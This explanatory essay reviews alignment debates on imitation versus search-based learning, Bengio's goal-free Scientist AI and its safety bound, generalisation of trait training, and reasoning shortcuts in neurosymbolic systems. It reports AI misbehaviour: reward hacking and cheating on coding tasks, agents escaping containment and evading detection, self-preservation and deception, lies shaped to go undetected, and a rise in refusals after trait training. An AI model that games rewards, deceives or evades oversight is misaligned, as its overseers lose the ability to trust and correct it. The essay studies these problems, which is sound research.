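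Large language models may already understand much of what people value, because predicting what people write requires a good idea of it. They got this understanding from an enormous amount of text, not through sample efficiency. The remaining task is to connect it to the model's behaviour. A more efficient learner might form a less fragile idea of human values. It might also need so few examples of good behaviour that people could check each one, and it might connect its behaviour to that general idea instead of learning a long list of special cases. These hopes are less far-reaching and more plausible than the idea that efficient learning produces good values by itself.

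### Judging an outcome and bringing it about

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that alignment should generalise further than capabilities, nearly the opposite of the sceptics' view. One reason is that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Most people would recognise that a cure for a disease is good without knowing how to find one. Similarly, a system might know what people would want in a new situation long before it could do much there. Language models offer some support for this argument, since they needed billions of tokens to become fluent but only thousands of human judgments to change how they used that fluency.

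Millidge's argument depends on a model's judgments about what people value governing its actions, while the sceptics' argument depends on a model being able to judge correctly and still act on something else, as a con artist may understand honesty very well. Thousands of raters' judgments are enough to change a model's conduct, which is evidence that the connection between judgment and action is easy to make in ordinary cases. But in those cases pleasing the raters and doing what people value usually lead to the same answer, so the change in conduct does not show what the model is acting on.

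AI systems may also be able to behave well without human-like values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares language models with image classifiers, which can be fooled by altered images that would not fool a person but may still be reliable enough to use. The safe behaviour of current models might come from a complicated mix of alien drives, and according to the essay, more powerful systems could plausibly behave at least as safely on the same basis. If so, AI doesn't need to learn the way people do for its values to generalise, and one reason to replace scaled pretraining disappears. But this argument assumes that drives which produce good conduct now will still do so when a system has many more options, which is the point in dispute.

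### How far rewarded good conduct spreads

The best experimental evidence on whether good conduct generalises comes from OpenAI experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to reward fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about what could go wrong. A language model wrote difficult conversations in twelve fields, such as law, education and engineering, with marking criteria for each conversation. In one, a warehouse director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes. A good answer finds a low-risk way to do this without updating the whole fleet at once.

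The team trained one model with 5 per cent of its reinforcement learning on these conversations and the rest on standard tasks, and trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on standard tasks alone. The team then gave both models 53 tests built by other researchers or other OpenAI teams. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and its decline was statistically significant on three.

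A narrower version of the experiment is more relevant to generalisation. The team trained another model in good conduct using only conversations about health, then tested it on other subjects. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement but still far from a perfect score.

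These results count against the strongest sceptical view, that a model would behave well only in situations close to its training examples. But a control experiment supports part of the sceptics' case. The team trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original rewards had improved results on seven. Training on difficult situations therefore produced no measurable improvement in conduct until people specified what to reward, but the improvement then extended well beyond the cases they had specified.

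Part of the gain could have come from refusing more often. The model trained on the traits refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But in cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The model might also have become better at noticing when it was being tested. On 16 tests based on data from real use, where this would be less of a problem, it did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The smaller gain is a reason for caution about the headline figure, but it does not prove that the model behaved better because it noticed the tests, since these 16 may differ from the rest in other ways.

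The good conduct was also fairly hard to undo. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trained model's score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The team did not repeat this experiment on the comparison model trained on standard tasks, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

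Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many forms of good conduct may depend on a few common tendencies. For example, tests of deception and of cheating at programming may both partly measure honesty. If so, a pretrained model would have a small class of likely ways to behave, in the sense used in the textbook bound, and a modest number of examples could pick one out. Their direct evidence is weak, however. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was only 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, but doing well on one test still predicts little about most of the others.

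If the suggestion is right, it complicates the case for alternatives to scaled pretraining. The models in this experiment learned good conduct from a small share of their reinforcement learning, presumably because earlier training on a huge amount of text had prepared them to. Developers of large models can therefore already get some of the promised benefit, since a fairly small set of moral examples can affect behaviour far beyond the subject it covers. But they still cannot check the text that shaped how a model generalises from those examples. A new kind of learner that did without that text would need an equally suitable bias built into its design. People might be able to inspect that bias, but nobody has shown how to specify one.

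Other fixes to language models' behaviour also generalise to new cases. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI systems searched for fixes for ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy. The fixes also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Like the OpenAI tests, these cover behaviour that people already know how to judge. The sceptics' argument is mainly about situations where developers cannot tell what a well-aligned system would do, and so could not score a test.

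A direct test of whether sample efficiency makes values generalise better would need two learners with the same skills, one of which had acquired them from far less data. Researchers would give both the same examples of good conduct and compare how they behaved in situations the examples didn't cover. Today's small models could be used to test simple rules in artificial settings. Researchers could not yet test the judgment that people want from an assistant, because no learner trained on a human-scale amount of text has the skills to exercise it.

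## What is lost and gained when a system stops imitating people

A language model learns its skills and much of its conduct from text that people wrote. A learner that needed only as much data as a child would have to get some of these elsewhere. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, expects such a learner to be far more dangerous than a language model, because it would lack the ordinary decency that comes with imitating people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees this imitation as a source of self-preservation and deception, and leads a project to build powerful AI without it.

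### Why imitation might be the safer method

Byrnes makes the case for imitation in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and more briefly in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence). He argues that an AI that does something difficult, such as founding a company and running it well for years, must have some way of finding the right actions, since random ones would almost never work. He thinks only two ways work in practice. The AI can do what a skilled person would do in its place, or it can have goals and search for actions that achieve them.

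Pretraining relies on imitation, because a language model acts by outputting the text it predicts. A child who hears speech learns to anticipate sounds, but the brain can't directly translate those predictions into the commands to the larynx muscles needed to speak. People imitate when they want to, so someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. A base model imitates both kinds of people, because its imitation doesn't depend on any such desire.

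Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of a language model's competence to imitation, and illustrates this with partly invented numbers. A network with random weights might produce a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1 per cent, training on human preferences to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems to 30 per cent. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and later training about 8, which makes pretraining's share 95 per cent. But eight bits are enough to single out one pattern of behaviour among 256, so later training could contribute very little of a model's skill and still determine how it behaves.

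The next premise is that a model that imitates people also picks up their ordinary restraint. People who behave kindly in a text are rarely preparing to betray someone, so a model that continues the text will usually stay kind. Human writing is therefore a fairly good alignment prior.

Search supplies none. The brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind would use model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system has a world model, which predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function, which scores what actually happens, and a critic, which learns to estimate future reward. To act, it imagines many plans of *n* steps and carries out the one with the highest value of

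*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ + *V*(*s*ₙ)

where each *r* is a reward it expects along the way, *s*ₙ is the situation in which the plan ends, and *V* is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from there. After each real step from *s* to *s*′, which brings an actual reward *r*, it corrects the critic:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + η[*r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here η sets the size of the correction. If a step turns out better than the critic predicted, the estimate goes up. A system like this can learn from little real experience because it can practice inside its world model, as EfficientZero V2 does with Atari games.

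Neither formula refers to how people act. In Byrnes's example, a planner that sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it. But seeing this doesn't make the planner want to queue or reluctant to push in. Similarly, a hunter may understand very well what an animal wants without wanting the animal to get it.

Byrnes calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". They turn the aim "it is good if the person is happy" into "make it as probable as possible that the person is happy", which drugging the person would achieve. A rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying, because the reward function can only penalize lies that are detected. Simple systems already exploit loopholes in their objectives, which is called specification gaming. For example, one paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

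Byrnes's last premise is that only search can take an AI far beyond what people know. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then checking whether they have developed whole new sciences. Humanity did roughly this between 30,000 BC and today, without training data from outside. Solving a hard problem in an existing field would not pass this test, which requires new fields built on other new fields. In February 2026, Byrnes thought that language models as then built could never pass it. On his argument, developers would therefore either move to another kind of AI or change language models until search dominated them, and both routes would lose the protection of imitation.

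If Byrnes's argument is right, it is a serious objection to replacing scaled pretraining with a brain-like learner. But it does not apply to every learner that needs little data. The BabyLM models, for example, learn from 100 million words or fewer and still imitate human text. The argument is about where a system's behaviour comes from, which can change while the amount of data stays the same.

### Whether decent conduct survives a mixture of methods

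Several people who replied to Byrnes in 2026 objected that developers already combine imitation with a lot of reinforcement learning. One doubted that 2025 studies playing down reinforcement learning's role would stay relevant for long. Byrnes answers that the computing power spent on reinforcement learning is a poor measure of its influence, because most of that computing power goes into generating attempts rather than changing the model's weights.

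Byrnes expects the mixture to get worse as reinforcement learning grows. In a hypothetical model after pretraining, 60 per cent of behaviour is good and stays good, 5 per cent is good only until there is an opportunity to exploit, and 35 per cent is rude or incoherent. Training on human preferences removes the last kind but does not separate the other two, so they grow to about 92 and 8 per cent, still in a ratio of 12 to 1. Rewards for success by any means then favour the opportunistic kind. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, with developers gaining competence by giving up trustworthiness. Better training tasks can reduce the loss of trustworthiness, but he does not know whether they can eliminate it.

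In OpenAI experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues, however, devoting a small share of reinforcement learning to good conduct improved behaviour broadly. So the loss depends heavily on what developers reward. Byrnes could reply that opportunistic behaviour is, by definition, the kind that ordinary tests miss.

A more ambitious objection is that a language model could keep human-like goals as it becomes good at pursuing them. One commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that such systems would stay "nice" if they were trained in good character from the start and that training continued alongside later learning. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes replies that an AI that keeps learning for centuries needs some test of which new ideas to keep, or its errors will pile up. He argues that whatever supplies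 that test becomes the AI's objective, and the influence of the original human text fades.

The commenter proposed including character training at every stage. This answers the point about dilution, because a fixed share of training, such as a tenth, would not shrink however long the system kept learning. It leaves open how anyone would judge good conduct in fields that no person understands. The commenter also suggested that the AI could check its conduct against its existing character, which works only while that character is still sound.

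Another objection is that Byrnes underestimates imitation. People invented writing and mathematics while mostly remaining ordinary people with friends and a conscience. A model that imitated them well enough would also imitate how they learn and invent, and wouldn't need ruthless search. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate "Joe today", and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. A model given the diaries of a thousand students would learn the subject and the students' usual mistakes, but not how to create a new subject.

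He thinks long notes would not make up for this. He imagines people from before linear algebra trying to develop it in a relay, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. Nobody would have time to absorb the earlier ideas well enough to add to them. The example is a good argument that learning has to change the learner, but it doesn't settle whether a model could learn by imitation how to make those changes. If it could, the best way to get safe invention might be to use more human data, including records of people learning over months and years.

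The hardest case for Byrnes is people, who search for ways to achieve their goals but are mostly not ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward function. He doubts that training an AI under close supervision would produce the same result, because evolution shaped the reward function over many generations, whereas developers write one and let the AI optimise it. One commenter argued that pretending to care about friends is hard to keep up. Byrnes thinks lying is emotionally tiring for people who care about others, but that keeping two stories apart is otherwise easy, as when someone discusses a television drama and then its actors. On this view, the restraint has to be in the reward function from the start.

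### Writing human restraint into a reward function

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who was for many years chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a system with a place for such instincts in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its world model predicts a simplified representation of what will happen next, so it need not predict every leaf on a tree. The system then plans the actions that lead to the lowest cost. For a situation *s* the cost is

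*C*(*s*) = *IC*(*s*) + *TC*(*s*)

The intrinsic cost *IC* is hard-wired, so learning cannot change it. The trainable critic *TC* learns to predict intrinsic costs further in the future. LeCun calls such systems objective-driven, and expects hard-wired guardrails to control them more reliably than training controls a language model, which can always produce an unexpected string of words.

Byrnes has argued in a separate post that this design has an unsolved alignment problem. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so his general argument applies directly. Hard-wiring stops the AI from unlearning its objective, but someone still has to write the right one. For example, LeCun suggested that a system might feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans, which would motivate empathy. A strong planner would look for the easiest way to perceive joy, which might be to drug people or surround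 itself with actors.

The critic can also misjudge a plan unlike any it has seen, and the correction comes only after the system has carried out the plan. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to learn continuously, so that is soon enough for most mistakes, but not if the plan was to rewrite the reward function or build another AI.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) looks for a better objective in human instincts. Byrnes proposes that much of human kindness comes from two drives. Sympathy Reward makes people feel good when they think that a friend is happy and bad when they think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes them feel good when they think that someone they like or admire approves of them, and over time this develops into pride in being honest or helpful. An AI could be built without two other drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering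 and pick fights. This is his own theory of how the brain works, and he warns against copying human instincts slavishly, since an AI would not grow up in a human body or at human speed.

These rewards depend on what the system is thinking about, not only on what it does. A reward based on behaviour alone cannot distinguish honesty from undetected lies. Byrnes estimates that the genome specifies compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, but nobody knows what those lines would be.

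An AI with only sympathy would still plan ruthlessly, and might keep everyone on heroin drips to maximise their pleasure. Valuing approval is supposed to counteract this by making the AI care about its own conduct and about what people want for themselves. But perhaps people value approval this way only because others might find them out. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent system could devise lies that no one would be able to discover, or alter people's minds until they adored it.

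He also gives the opposing argument that some pride in good conduct seems not to depend on the risk of getting caught. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and no one can win a cartoon character's approval by manipulating it.

Another open problem is which beings the drives would cover. People respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, which bacteria lack. An AI that responded to slightly different cues might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes tentatively favours an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and telling it to people, even when they don't want to hear it. This AI resembles the honest scientist Bengio wants to build, except that Bengio's would have no drives.

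### The case against imitating people

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same training process as Byrnes and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. People have goals, so a model playing a human character may act on that character's goals even if the prompt never mentions them. Many characters in human writing would lie or disobey to stay alive and free if they were in the AI's position, and developers can't anticipate every prompt that might lead the model to play one.

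Imitation also doesn't keep an AI at a human level. A model learns from almost everyone's writing, and many copies of it can run at once and exchange information quickly. Ordinary human selfishness would be much more dangerous in such a system than in one person.

Imitation also makes it hard to get the truth from a model. If a training text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the model learns that people write such things, but not whether the sentence is true. Adding "only make true statements" to a prompt does not solve this, because people who promise to tell the truth sometimes lie or make mistakes, and a good imitator would too.

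Bengio and Byrnes agree that reinforcement learning adds dangers of its own. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio discusses incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. He attributes these incidents mainly to rewards. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, and raters who reward whatever they approve of also reward successful flattery. Imitation may reinforce the drive for self-preservation, because that drive appears throughout human writing. The agents had been trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the incidents don't show how much each contributed.

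The experiments by Tice and colleagues partly support both views, because they suggest that imitation can pass on bad conduct, as Bengio fears, and good conduct, as Byrnes hopes. Both could be right about human writing, since Byrnes's argument requires only that it contain far more lasting decency than treachery, and Bengio's requires only that it contain enough treachery for some prompt to bring out.

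Bengio and colleagues also accept that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a suitable prompt can make it goal-directed. They object mainly to the step that Byrnes values, in which the system turns a prediction about people into its own action.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Their alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate what is true and have no goals of its own. It is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version.

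The first stage rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If the owner of a bridge writes that it is safe, the data records that the owner wrote this on a certain date. "The bridge is safe" becomes a separate statement whose truth is unknown. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter the data as facts.

A made-up case shows what the separation achieves. Suppose that 70 per cent of such bridges are safe, and that owners call a safe bridge safe 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 80 per cent of the time. The probability that the owner will write "it is safe" is

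0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.905

A model asked to continue the owner's letter should therefore write this about nine times in ten. But once the owner has written it, the probability that the bridge really is safe is

0.7 × 0.95 / 0.905 ≈ 0.73

The estimate was 70 per cent, and the letter has barely changed it. Scientist AI would answer the question about the bridge and treat the letter as something to explain.

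At the next stage, a neural network, the Predictor, learns to give such probabilities for any statement. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a set of starting assumptions. For difficult questions, a second model, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as "an inspector found cracks in March". The Predictor assigns a probability to each, and the system averages over the possibilities. For each claim in the data, the Explainer has to account for whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues assume that a shared fact will usually explain many reports better than a separate story about each writer. They also assume that this way of reasoning will carry over to subjects such as politics, where the data contains many claims and few direct measurements. They acknowledge that both assumptions need testing.

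The most important rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone releases its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the bank then fails because depositors saw the forecast and withdrew their money. Developers who selected versions of the Predictor by how often their published forecasts came true would favour versions that cause the outcomes they forecast. Under the rule, developers may judge a version only on data fixed beforehand. The Predictor can still answer questions about what a forecast would cause. When publishing either of two forecasts would make it come true, such as "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive", a separate program chooses between them by criteria that people can audit.

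That program also decides whether to release an answer at all. For a harm *H* that people have specified, it asks the Predictor for the probability of *H* if it releases the answer and if it withholds it, and computes

Δ = ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]

where *p*₁ is the probability with release and *p*₀ the probability without. It withholds the answer if Δ reaches a chosen threshold. If release would raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, Δ is 0.69. If release would raise it from 40 to 50 per cent, Δ is only 0.41, even though the second increase is a hundred times larger in percentage points. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first answer and allow the second, so developers would have to choose it with care where the danger is already high. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option.

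This leaves people to define harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that held up under strong optimisation would arguably already solve alignment. Their definition can be less robust, because training does not optimise against it and the Predictor can weigh several readings of it. Scientist AI would also not learn which moral views are correct. It records moral statements as things people said, and they do not promise that it will converge on moral truth.

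### What the safety proof assumes

Even with honest training, a network might by chance become a dangerous Predictor, one that underestimates harm in just the cases where that lets a disaster happen. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

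They expect *R* to be tiny because a disaster would take many coordinated errors, and *C* to be small because no part of training rewards a Predictor for bringing about particular events. Both expectations are plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* and does not prove one. A critic could say this assumes away the main worry, that training might favour hidden goals for some unintended reason. It is also hard to confirm from the outside that training follows the rule about consequences.

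The proof covers only the Predictor's own hidden goals, not misuse, honest mistakes, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of one. The guarantee is relative to what the data supports, so a danger with no evidence in the data could go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network might encode beliefs it cannot put into words, which the Explainer would not reveal.

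Scientist AI is still under development. The July 2026 paper states requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished procedure. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and testing core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI systems.

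In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed making the early guardrail by fine-tuning an existing leading model, and only later training a system from scratch. The early version would therefore still rest on scaled pretraining. They predicted that the later system, which nobody had yet built, would need less real-world data, because simple scientific principles can explain many observations and the world model can generate further examples for training.

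### Whether useful thinking needs goals

Scientist AI and Byrnes's planner would both learn about people without coming to want what they want. Byrnes sees this as the loss of kindness, while Bengio sees it as the removal of selfishness. Who is right depends largely on whether a system without wants can do enough.

A commenter suggested to Byrnes keeping a brain-like world model and discarding the part that learned to act. Byrnes answered that even private thought needs reinforcement learning. When a mathematician tries a method of proof and it fails, he becomes less likely to try it on similar problems, and over a career these adjustments make him an expert. Without such adjustments, a world model would have no good way to decide what to think about next.

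The Explainer is Bengio's answer to this problem. It also has to learn which ideas are worth considering, but its training scores those ideas by how well they explain fixed data. Bob's success likewise depends on whether a proof works, not on its effects on the wider world. So some of the learning that Byrnes considers necessary might fit within Bengio's rule. Learning to run a company would not, because the system would have to try things and learn from what happened.

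For that kind of work, Bengio and colleagues would put the Predictor inside a larger program that takes actions. They acknowledge that a user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a given goal would do and then doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes safe agentic extensions as current research. If companies want AI that acts independently, the Predictor's lack of goals will protect people only to the extent that the program around it is safe.

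### Observations that would favour each side

Byrnes has named three results that would confuse him, though he says this is weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model only by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the model was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if trained models did things that their base models had only around a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of doing, however cleverly researchers sampled from them.

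The test without pretraining would be the most informative, but only for a system that could model people well enough to deceive them, which AlphaZero cannot do.

Researchers could test Bengio's claim about imitation by training two models on the same text, one to continue it and one to judge which of its claims are true. If only the first tended to protect itself when given the means to act, imitation would be the likely cause. Both models would need the same surrounding program and instructions, since a model that only outputs probabilities cannot resist anything by itself.

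Researchers could also look for the coordinated errors that a dangerous Predictor would have to make. If its errors on 1,000 questions about harm were independent and equally likely to go either way, about 500 would be underestimates, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 600 would be alarming, although a gap in the data could also bias many answers in the same direction. A count near 500 would be weaker evidence of safety, because a Predictor with a hidden goal might err only on the few questions that mattered.

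The dispute over today's models may be easier to settle. Researchers could measure self-preservation in one model before, during and after long reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. A high rate at the start would point to imitation as the source, and a low rate that climbed during training would support Byrnes.

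## Whether labelled symbols show what a system represents

Researchers mostly have to infer a language model's goals from its behaviour, because its billions of weights are unlabelled. A structured-knowledge system has parts with labels like "pedestrian" and "red light", and people can follow the rules that connect them. These labels and rules show what the system represents only if each part tracks the thing its label refers to.

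### The sprinkler network without its names

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that logical, probabilistic and causal models look readable because people wrote the labels. The example is a small causal network of the kind found in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely someone is to run a sprinkler. Either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The network gives any combination of these five things the probability

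P(*a*) · P(*b* | *a*) · P(*c* | *a*) · P(*d* | *b*, *c*) · P(*e* | *d*)

where *a* is the season, *b* the sprinkler, *c* the rain, *d* the wetness of the pavement and *e* its slipperiness.

Replacing the five names with random strings would not change the network's calculations. Nothing in the mathematics connects *c* to rain, and the same formula could describe how the season affects the temperature of a bedroom and how much its owner exercises, how both affect the owner's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

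Wentworth sees interpretability as the problem of connecting a system's internals to the world. In a neural network, success might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. In a causal model, it would mean working out what each node stands for with the names hidden. Wentworth concludes that the problem is the same in both kinds of system, and that people are no better at solving it for one than for the other. It may even be lucky that neural networks are the more successful approach, since nobody assumes they already know what an unlabelled neuron means.

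This conclusion is narrower than the post's title. Someone could accept the conclusion and still find it much easier to follow how a causal network gets from one symbol to the next.

### What structure offers besides names

Several commenters on the post replied that engineers can tie symbols to the world when they build a system. A program can look up the season in a calendar and read the sprinkler's state from a sensor on its valve, so anyone can check where each value comes from. A network trained for accuracy might learn to override the sensor in some circumstances, which could make it more reliable but harder to understand. The answer was that variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind, but that the problem is admittedly much worse in a system of the same size built by a training procedure.

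Whether a label is accurate also depends on what developers optimise. If they train one part of a self-driving car to find lane boundaries and score it on accuracy, they have evidence that the name "lane boundary" fits. If they instead train the whole car end to end for good driving, that part may do whatever helps the car as a whole. The commenter who drew this distinction thought separate parts would let developers build larger systems before alignment failed catastrophically, but perhaps with much worse performance, because end-to-end training is powerful. Someone who replied agreed that this makes structured systems somewhat easier to interpret, but maintained that the central problem stays the same.

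Another commenter argued that it helps to know how a system draws its conclusions. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on a huge causal model, they would have made great progress in understanding it, even if they still didn't understand most of the causal model. Developers who build a causal model and run a standard inference procedure on it know the method from the start, and there are fewer parts of the system where a dangerous computation could go unnoticed. Wentworth's argument affects this reply less than the others, because it would still hold if every label were a random string.

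Byrnes agreed with Wentworth but thought the title was too strong. A method that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000. If the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion, the smaller might still be easier in some sense, but people couldn't understand either one.

A researcher in probabilistic programming, or writing models of uncertain events as computer programs, gave examples of large models that people can still read. The Unity game engine simulates a physical world, Pixar's RenderMan simulates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates the spread of epidemics. Each may be too large for one person to understand fully, but the researcher considered them far more interpretable than learned neural models.

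But people wrote those programs, and each covers a limited subject. The reply in the discussion was that a general AI would need a model of the whole world, from the usual colour of tyres to which inequality to try on a certain kind of maths problem. Such a model would have billions of parts that a learning procedure had created and nobody had named. The researcher suggested that language models could name them, as they already do for computer code whose names have been scrambled. It is much less clear how they would name the hunches that guide a leading physicist, and people would have to check every name.

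Part of this disagreement is about the word "interpretable". One commenter imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, and called it interpretable because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. By Wentworth's standard, it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because it tracks greenness and the label is wrong. But reading the code exposes the wrong label. People lose that advantage when a neural network produces the symbol, as in many neurosymbolic systems.

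### Twenty-seven ways to make the right decision

In the most studied systems, a neural network takes an image and assigns a probability to each combination of symbols, such as "pedestrian, no red light". A fixed rule then turns the symbols into a decision. Developers usually train the network using only the correct decision for each image, because paying people to label every object is expensive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses how the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it reaches the right decisions through symbols whose meanings do not match their labels.

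Shortcuts are possible because of how such a system calculates the probability of a decision *y* for an image *x*:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*), summed over every combination of symbols *c* for which the rule gives *y*

Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go", and the image shows a pedestrian and no red light. One network gives a probability of 0.9 to "pedestrian only" and 0.1 to "neither". Another gives 0.9 to "red light only" and 0.1 to "neither". Both stop with probability 0.9, so both get the same training penalty, −ln 0.9 or about 0.105, even though only the first network identified the pedestrian.

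A real scene can contain only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither, and the system has a combination of symbols for each. If it always represents the same kind of scene by the same combination, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings from scenes to symbols. To make every decision correctly, the system must represent the empty scene as "neither", the only combination for which the rule outputs go. It can represent each of the other three scenes by any of the three combinations that mean stop. So 1 × 3³ = 27 mappings produce the correct decision every time, but only one of them represents every scene correctly.

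In general, if *M* combinations of symbols lead to the same decision, that decision contributes a factor of *M*^*M* to the total number of mappings, so the total grows very fast as symbols are added. Adding a symbol for a green light, which this rule does not use, would produce six combinations that mean stop and two that mean go, giving 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 mappings. More training images would not rule any of these out, because they all make the right decision in every possible scene.

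A shortcut does no harm in the original task, because the car stops whenever it should, but it can become dangerous when someone reuses the symbols. Marconato and colleagues imagine using them in an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. Suppose the network has swapped the two symbols, and the ambulance may proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When someone is crossing and there is no red light, the system registers a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. When there is a red light and nobody is crossing, the system registers a pedestrian, so the ambulance stops unnecessarily.

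The swap is only one of the dangerous mappings. The ambulance will drive towards someone if the network represents either kind of scene with a pedestrian as "red light only". A safe mapping must represent each of those two scenes as "pedestrian only" or "both", which leaves two options for each. A scene with only a red light can be represented in any of the three ways without affecting safety here. So 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of the 27 mappings are safe and 15 are not, although all 27 led to perfect driving under the old rule.

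Shortcuts also undermine the explanations that make such systems attractive. If the car with swapped symbols stopped for a pedestrian, it would give a red light as the reason. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) add in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that formal checks can fail for the same reason. A proof that the ambulance never drives on when "pedestrian" is true would be valid for the system with swapped symbols, but it would not protect pedestrians, because that system's "pedestrian" symbol stands for a red light.

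### How often shortcuts appear

A system could find the right mapping out of 27 by luck, or because it is easier to learn. Marconato and colleagues tested how often this happens with three common ways of combining a network with logical rules. DeepProbLog applies the rules whenever the system runs, using probabilities as in the formula above. Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty in training, and Logic Tensor Networks turn them into statements that can be partly true.

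One task was to add two handwritten digits. A network that processes both digits together can take a shortcut by labelling a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, which still gives the right sum. The training set contained every possible pair of digits, and the team trained copies of each kind of system until 30 solved the task almost perfectly. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7 per cent of the DeepProbLog copies, 82.9 per cent of those trained with Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks.

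The rate dropped to zero for all three methods when the same network had to read each digit separately. This is because two images of a 4 must add up to 8, and a network that reads both the same way can get 8 only by reading each as a 4. The same is true of every other digit.

This fix depends on having the right examples. In another experiment, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The team measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The three systems scored between 85 and 99 for the sums but less than 1 for the digits, which means they got most sums right while misidentifying nearly every digit.

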